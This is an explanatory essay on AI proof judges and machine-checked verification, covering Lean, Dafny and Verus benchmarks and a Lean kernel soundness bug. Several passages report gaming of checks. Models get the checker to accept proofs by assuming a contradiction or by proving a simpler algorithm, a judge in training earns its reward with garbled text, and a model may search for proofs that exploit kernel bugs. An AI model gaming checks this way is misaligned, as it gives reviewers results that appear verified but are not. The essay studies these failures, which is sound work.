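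The training labels could pass on mistakes that the labelling models share. If all of those models accept a wrong proof, it gets labelled "correct", and training rewards the new judge for accepting it too. The human checks limit this problem but can't remove it, because people looked at only a small sample.

A trained judge may also do well only on proofs like those it has seen. Yang and colleagues tested another judge built from the same small model but trained only on the human-labelled Open Proof Corpus. It scored 82.0% on that corpus but 64.6% on their own test, where the untrained model scored seven points higher.

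### Using a proof checker to label the steps

Training a judge to find the faulty step requires a label for every step, and labels from experts are expensive. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got these labels from Lean, the proof checker. They gave a Claude model the statement of a theorem and asked for a proof in numbered sentences, each with a matching line of Lean code. The model didn't receive Lean's output, so it couldn't correct its mistakes.

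Lean then checked the code. The team labelled every step before the first failure as correct, and the failed step and everything after it as incorrect. Lean can reject correct mathematics because of a coding detail, so another call to a model read the error message, tried once to fix coding mistakes and classified the failure. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The trained judge reads only the English sentences, so it can check proofs that nobody has written in Lean.

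The labels for wrong steps are noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and rated 13 of each 30 as sound.

Training on them still worked well. The small model Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of the 200 test proofs before training and 74.7% afterwards. It reached 60.3% after the same amount of training on PRM800K, an older collection of human labels. The test proofs came from the same process as the training data, so results on other collections matter more. On IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, compared with 57.0% after training on the human labels. The four commercial models, without special training, scored between 80.7% and 85.4%. On ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions, training on the human labels produced the better judge.

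PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers, while the new collection contains proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

### Revising a proof until the judge accepts it

A judge's criticism can also help a model repair its own proof. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a typical procedure. One model writes a proof, and another either accepts it or says where it fails and why. The first model then tries again until the second accepts a proof or the loop reaches its limit. After a person has checked that the formal statement matches the original, the accepted proof goes to Lean.

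Such loops help models solve problems. Barkallah and colleagues mention one by Huang and Yang that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the small experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, revising editorials in this way generally helped a little.

But the loop stops when the judge has no more objections, so any errors left in the final proof are ones the judge missed. Barkallah and colleagues also describe a failure that Dang and colleagues named the "Cognitive Well", in which the grader misses the same basic mistake across a family of related proofs. Dang and colleagues dealt with it by checking individual claims from the proof in a new conversation, without the surrounding argument.

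Judges are more likely to miss an error somewhere in a long proof. Liu describes Danus, a system of AI agents that built a proof from 499 smaller results, each approved by an AI judge. If each approved result had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 499 was wrong. Liu reports that Danus's judge occasionally accepted errors, one of the reasons for developing OSVerify.

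### Choosing the proof that the judge likes best

A similar problem arises when a model writes many proofs and a judge picks the best one. Suppose all 100 attempts at a hard problem are wrong. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of accepting each one, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Even at 0.1%, the rate for three independent judges in the first table, the chance is almost 10%. Writing more proofs makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass because of a weakness in the judge.

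Selection can still be useful when some attempts are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write 256 proofs of an olympiad problem it could barely solve. The same model compared pairs of proofs in a knockout tournament until 16 were left, then judged each remaining proof 32 times. The proof with the highest average score was correct half the time, while the tournament alone never picked a correct one.

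The 48 wrong proofs that GPT-5 judged came from various methods of this kind, applied to two harder problems. GPT-5 accepted 15% of them, although it was much stronger than the model that wrote them. Selection may have raised that figure, but the team didn't report GPT-5's verdicts on unselected proofs for the same problems.

A moderately accurate judge helps only a little in selecting a correct proof. On IMO-GradingBench, the judge trained on Lean's labels chose a correct proof from 16 candidates 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The judge trained on human labels did so 33.2% of the time. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, so its choice was often close to random.

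A judge may reward features that have nothing to do with the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the Open Proof Corpus proofs. The classifier couldn't follow an argument, but it judged 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. One clue was a row of three hyphens between sections, which OpenAI's reasoning models used consistently. Those models also wrote more of the correct proofs. Selecting proofs with such a judge would favour those that contain the hyphens.

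Training a model to write proofs that a judge accepts could make this worse, because the model would learn whatever the judge rewards. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a trained AI judge to train its proof writer. None of the experiments described here tested whether such training makes wrong proofs more convincing, so the evidence is indirect, and it is also mixed.

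Yang and colleagues' judge learned to exploit a weak reward during training. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so an assessment full of repeated or malformed text earned the full reward if its verdict was right. In the failed runs they examined, the model usually degenerated within five to ten training steps after such text appeared. They fixed this by having another model withhold the reward from garbled assessments. In a different version, the model learned to write almost no reasoning while its reward still looked good.

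Zhang's experiment with weak program tests is more reassuring, because a small model rewarded for many wrong programs ended up hardly any worse.

### Can an AI critic help a person decide?

An AI judge might be more useful if it listed possible errors and left the verdict to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this on programs for hard contest problems. They had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions and made pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Paid reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which program in a pair was correct, without running any code. Some also saw an AI critique of each program.

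The critiques had a small effect in the right direction, but it was not statistically significant. The team suspects the comparison was uneven. Getting programs that were hard to tell apart had taken many attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the resulting bugs.

The same critics did better on ordinary programming. In 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred critiques from CriticGPT, a model trained to write them, to critiques written by people. And 60% of the time, they preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person working alone. These preferences don't show that the critiques helped anyone reach the right verdict.

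The negative result is more than two years old, and today's models are far better at finding bugs in contest programs. Some newer evidence comes from a forum post that used weaker AI models in place of human judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that several of these judges became more accurate on code and logic problems after reading a stronger model's criticism. Of those that didn't improve, some only summarised the criticism without engaging with it, and others were already as good as the critic. Letting the two sides reply to each other brought no further gain.

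Critics can now also give a person a failing test case, which is more useful than an opinion. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 can usually write an input that breaks a wrong program. If the input is small enough, a person can work through it by hand and see the program fail. When a critic finds no such input, the person still has to judge the argument that the program is correct, and the 2024 experiment didn't include such an argument.

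## Does a machine-checked proof settle the question?

Even when nobody can find an input that breaks a program, somebody has to check the argument that it is correct. A proof checker can do this, because it rejects any proof with a gap, however confidently the proof is written. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof it accepts establishes that the program meets its formal specification, a statement in logical language of what the program must do. But somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes the right problem, whether the program is fast enough, and whether the verified code is the code that people run.

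AI models became much better at writing machine-checked proofs during 2026. Most of the evidence for this comes from programs and algorithms, unlike the evidence on AI judges.

### A specification for the coin problem

In Dafny and Verus, two systems for writing verified programs, "requires" marks a condition on the input and "ensures" marks a condition on the output. For the fewest-coins problem, with output r, the conditions could be:

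```
requires  there are 1 to 100 coin values, each from 1 to 1,000,000
requires  the sum x is from 1 to 1,000,000
ensures   if r ≠ −1, some payment of x uses exactly r coins
ensures   if r ≠ −1, every payment of x uses at least r coins
ensures   if r = −1, no payment of x exists
```

A payment here is a choice of how many times to use each coin so that the values add up to x. A real specification would state this definition and each condition as formulas.

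Without the fourth line, the specification is too weak. It then requires only coins that add up to the right amount, and with coins 1, 3 and 4 the faulty greedy rule always finds some. The proof is easy, with the loop invariant that the coins chosen so far and the amount still to pay add up to x. This is true at the start, taking a coin preserves it, and at the end nothing is left to pay. A checker would rightly accept this proof, but it doesn't show that the rule uses the fewest coins. Dropping the last line would be worse, since a program that always printed −1 would then meet the specification.

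With all five lines in place, the greedy rule has no valid proof, because it pays 6 with three coins when two are enough. The table method has a valid proof, and the proof's author supplies the loop invariant from the written proof, a lemma (helper theorem) for the induction step, and a measure of progress, such as the number of empty entries. The checker then tests all three, and also tests whether the invariant implies the "ensures" lines when the loop ends.

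Dafny and Verus pass these claims to an automatic solver, which fills in many of the small steps. In Lean and Isabelle, a person, a model or an automated tool has to spell out the proof in full, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the checker also rejects a correct program if its invariant is too weak. Suppose a loop starts with a = 1 and b = 2 and multiplies a by b in every round. The statement "a is positive" is true throughout, but it fails as an invariant because on its own it allows b to be −2, which would make a negative in the next round. Adding "b is positive" fixes the proof.

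### Textbook algorithms in early 2026

In *ALGOVERI* (February 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues gave models specifications for 77 textbook algorithms and asked for a program with a proof for each. The specifications had the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash could revise its answer up to 15 times after seeing the checker's error messages, and GPT-5.3 Codex up to eight times. An AI judge then read each program the checker accepted to check whether it used the requested algorithm.

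| Model and system | Accepted by the checker, out of 77 | Also accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lean | 18 | 9 |

The judge rejected half of the Lean programs by GPT-5.3 Codex that the checker had accepted. According to Zhao and colleagues, models got such programs accepted in two ways. Some cheated, for example by telling the checker to assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Others proved a simpler algorithm correct instead of the one in the task. Strict settings can block the first trick but not the second, because the proof is valid if the simpler algorithm meets the specification.

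### A thousand contest problems

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems into verification tasks in Rust, a programming language that Verus supports. GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models tested. On its first attempt, it wrote a working program for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. When given a correct program and specification, it proved that the program met the specification for only 13.8% of the problems (13.95% in the May 2026 version). It produced a correct program, specification and proof together for 6.8%.

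Feedback from the checker made a large difference. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% when it made ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% when it spent ten rounds repairing the same proof.

By October, the proof-writing task was solved. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. The agents could run Lean without limit while working, and 71% of the proofs passed their first official check.

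One of the problems is to reverse the digits of an integer, or return 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The program tracks the digits left to move and the digits already moved. For 123, this pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found the invariant that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. The specification also defines the expected answer by moving one digit at a time, but without a size limit during the calculation. If the same misunderstanding of the problem appeared in both the program and the specification, Lean would therefore still accept the proof.

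The 14% and 100% results aren't directly comparable, because the October agents used a newer model, more tools and many rounds of feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Those Verus proofs were already public, so the model may have seen them. The Lean proofs didn't exist before, although a model could have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus version.

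The problems were also known to be provable, because Xie and colleagues had dropped any that an agent and a human expert couldn't verify in about 40 minutes. They had left out problems that need floating-point numbers or complex data structures as well. So the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could prove a new and difficult algorithm correct.

For problems of this kind, though, failure to find a proof is now useful evidence that a program is wrong. Suppose that 90% of the programs someone submits are correct. If a prover succeeds on 14% of the correct ones, a failure raises the chance that the program is wrong from 10% to 11%. If it succeeds on 99% of them, a failure raises that chance to about 92%. The benchmark contained no wrong programs, so nobody has tested this directly.

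### Published algorithms

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify 37 algorithms from the scientific literature, mostly in graph theory. Starting from published algorithms is closer to checking a new proposal. The agent first turns the publication into pseudocode and writes a specification. A person reviews both, and software then locks the specification and every definition it depends on. Locking the definitions matters because changing the definition of "payment", for example, could weaken the coin specification without changing any of its five lines.

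Before attempting a proof, the agent tests the specification and the invariants on random inputs. It also makes small changes to the program's state and looks for cases like b = −2 above, where an invariant holds before a round and fails after it. This saves effort on proofs that cannot succeed. When the solver still could not complete seven proofs after every attempt to assist it, the tests showed that the statements were false.

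The hardest finished case was an algorithm by Hopcroft and Tarjan that tests whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points. Its Dafny file has 9,731 lines, and verification took 14 days. As far as Wesselink and colleagues know, nobody had produced a machine-checked proof of it before. They used a version that later researchers had corrected, so the algorithm as first published needed more checking than it got. The verification of a related algorithm is still unfinished after 16,658 lines.

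These algorithms are famous, and the models' training data probably included material about them. Human involvement also varied between cases. According to the paper, people only chose the problem and monitored progress for Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many points of a network as possible, so it is unclear how closely anyone reviewed the specification Claude wrote.

In *IsaGraphLib*, Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues (2026) describe a larger Isabelle library of about 300,000 lines that covers shortest routes, network flows, matching and other problems. They developed about a third of it with language models. They could not feasibly read every AI-written proof, so they reviewed the models' plans, definitions and specifications, where the checker would not catch a wrong choice.

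### Claims from new research papers

Models do much worse on new theory. *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took one central claim from each of 143 theoretical computer science papers accepted by conferences in 2025 and 2026. Models had eight attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, proving 28.7% of the claims when given the correct Lean statement. When it had to write the Lean statement itself from a claim in ordinary language, it succeeded on only 11.2%.

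That second figure probably understates how many translations were faithful. A translation counted only if an automatic search proved in Lean that the model's statement and the experts' statement imply each other. This test would reject the weak coin specification, which follows from the full specification but does not imply it. But it can also reject a faithful translation, because the search may fail to prove that two statements are equivalent when they use different definitions.

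A model can prove the research claims in Lean with human help. To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol prove all 143, one small result at a time. The model worked from the published proofs, and experts checked and corrected its work. The finished proofs average 1,888 lines.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

A Lean badge on an AI-written result can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, proposes four questions to ask first:

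1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean actually accepts the proof?
3. Does the proof rely only on Lean's standard axioms?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it too?

The third question matters because an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare "the greedy rule always uses the fewest coins" as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Serbanuta and colleagues ruled this out by allowing only the three standard axioms and requiring the theorem to match, character for character, the version the agent had received.

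The first question is harder to automate. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof would appear to succeed.

Sometimes a paper's main result isn't even stated in Lean. This was the case for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, though Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For a paper on an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, the main Lean theorem was one of the paper's corollaries.

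The same thing happens on a small scale. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a post on a personal website, applied the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### How specifications go wrong

Specifications for programs have similar faults. One LeetCode problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if it isn't there. An early VeriContest specification didn't require each position to be −1 or at least zero, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Xie and colleagues found this by running the specification on outputs they knew to be wrong. The method exposed 60 specifications that were too weak, all of which experts had already reviewed.

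Tests don't find every such fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of Verina, an older benchmark that had been validated with tests.

Translating a specification from one system to another can also introduce errors. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with tests. An agent reviewed another 169 one by one, and two more got a special check. Of the remaining 178, the paper describes a review of only 40, which found no errors. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 7% among the rest.

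The original problem may also be ambiguous. The largest sum of a run of neighbouring numbers in −3, −1, −2 is −1 if the run must contain at least one number, and 0 if it may be empty. A checker would accept a correct proof for either reading, and only the person who posed the problem can say which one they meant.

### The written argument can still be wrong

A Lean proof may reveal less than readers expect about whether the original prose proof is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model translating a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the model has changed the argument along the way.

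For example, if someone gives a false reason why the greedy rule works for coins 1, 2 and 4, a capable model could replace the bad step with a good one and produce a proof that passes the checker, even though the written argument is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues find that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the machine-checked theorem, but readers can't rely on the Lean proof to confirm the written steps.

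They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program eventually stops. No program can solve even the halting problem in every case, so no translator can handle every text without failing. The result gives little indication of how often a good model would fail on a 200-word contest problem.

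### Speed, and the code that people run

The five lines of the coin specification set no limit on running time. The function that recomputes the same amounts over and over satisfies all five but would still be far too slow. Likewise, a slow sorting method and a fast one both satisfy the usual specification of sorting. In AlgoVeri, one of the simpler programs that models submitted was a union-find structure, which tracks which items belong together, without the step that speeds up later searches. VeriContest also leaves speed out of the proof and relies on the contest sites' time limits.

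Abdulaziz and colleagues proved a time bound for one complicated network-flow method, Orlin's algorithm, by defining a second function that follows the same steps and adds up the work each one takes. They leave time bounds for the rest of the library to future work. For the coin table, the equivalent would be a counter that goes up whenever the program looks at a coin, with a proof that the counter never exceeds n times x. Such a proof would limit the number of steps, but the time in seconds would still depend on the machine.

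Some proofs don't show that the program stops. For the fast versions of its algorithms, IsaGraphLib uses a framework for partial correctness, which guarantees only that the answer is right if the program finishes.

The proof may also be about slightly different code. Serbanuta and colleagues proved theorems about Lean translations of Rust programs. They ran the translations of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust versions. For the other 902, readers have to trust the translation software. The team also had to rewrite the code or part of the specification for 27 problems before translating them. In two of these, they replaced a hash table, which finds items quickly, with a plain list, so a time bound for the new version wouldn't apply to the original.

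A mathematical proof may ignore the limits of real computers. Abdulaziz and colleagues exported their code with 32-bit integers. If a proof assumes integers of unlimited size, it doesn't cover inputs that overflow 32-bit ones. Marking unreachable sums with the largest integer carries the same danger. In their benchmarks, an older verified program failed on large graphs because of an overflow while building its tables.

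Verified code can also be slow, sometimes by a factor of about 100 for the more complex algorithms. One solution is to let fast, unverified software find the answer and have a small verified program check it. Suppose the software reports that the shortest route from A to B is 10 km. To support this, it can give every town a number, 0 for A and 10 for B, such that the numbers at the two ends of a road never differ by more than the road's length. Any route from A to B must then be at least 10 km long, and the checker only has to look at each road once to confirm this. Abdulaziz and colleagues use this approach for network flows and matching, with the slower verified algorithm as a fallback. With checking, the whole process took at most 3.7 times as long as the unverified solver alone. Each check confirms only one answer, which may be all that a user needs.

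### When the checker is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator, de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Nanoda did make that check, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. The proof was built to exploit both bugs. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of getting a minimal example. According to Lean's release note (2026), the kernel bug worked even against comparator, a tool for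 checking that a submitted proof proves the intended statement.

De Moura argues that a second kernel still helps, because fooling both took two separate bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is more sceptical. He writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error the main kernel let through. He adds that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

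An honest author was unlikely to trigger this bug, since it required sending unusual definitions straight to the kernel. A model that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to trigger it. Using two kernels offers much less protection if the model can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

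Lean has since added a single command that rechecks a proof with several kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision, together with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Lean also includes a version in Rust, which is unlikely to have the same bugs.

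### What is left for an AI judge

When a proof is machine-checked, an AI judge can compare the specification with the problem instead of following the argument. This usually means reading much less. In VeriContest, the median problem has a description of 206 words, a specification of 26 lines and a proof of 94 lines. In IsaGraphLib, the proofs are more than eight times as long as the definitions and specifications together.

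The judge can also use machines to help check the specification. One useful test is to ask for a proof that it allows only one answer for each input. The full coin specification passes, but the weak one fails because, for coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, it allows 2, 3, 4 or 6 as the answer. Zhao and colleagues used a related test on some of their hardest specifications, removing each condition in turn to confirm that the specification would then allow unwanted behaviour.

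These tests don't show whether the specification describes the right problem. If the specification allowed each coin only once, it would still give exactly one answer for 6, namely −1, but the original problem's answer is 2. To notice this, the judge has to reread the problem and see that it allows repeated coins. AI judges have made this kind of mistake by misreading tasks or adding their own requirements, and there is little direct evidence of how often they do so when comparing a specification with a problem.

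A judge also has to check whatever the specification leaves out, such as whether the program uses the requested method and runs fast enough. If nobody has written a formal proof, the judge has to check the whole prose argument, even if the author has divided it into modules as Barkallah and colleagues do.

Some theorems require many definitions just to state. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. To understand the theorem's statement in Lean, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which aren't in Lean's human-checked library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a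 mistake in the statement that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it easier to prove.
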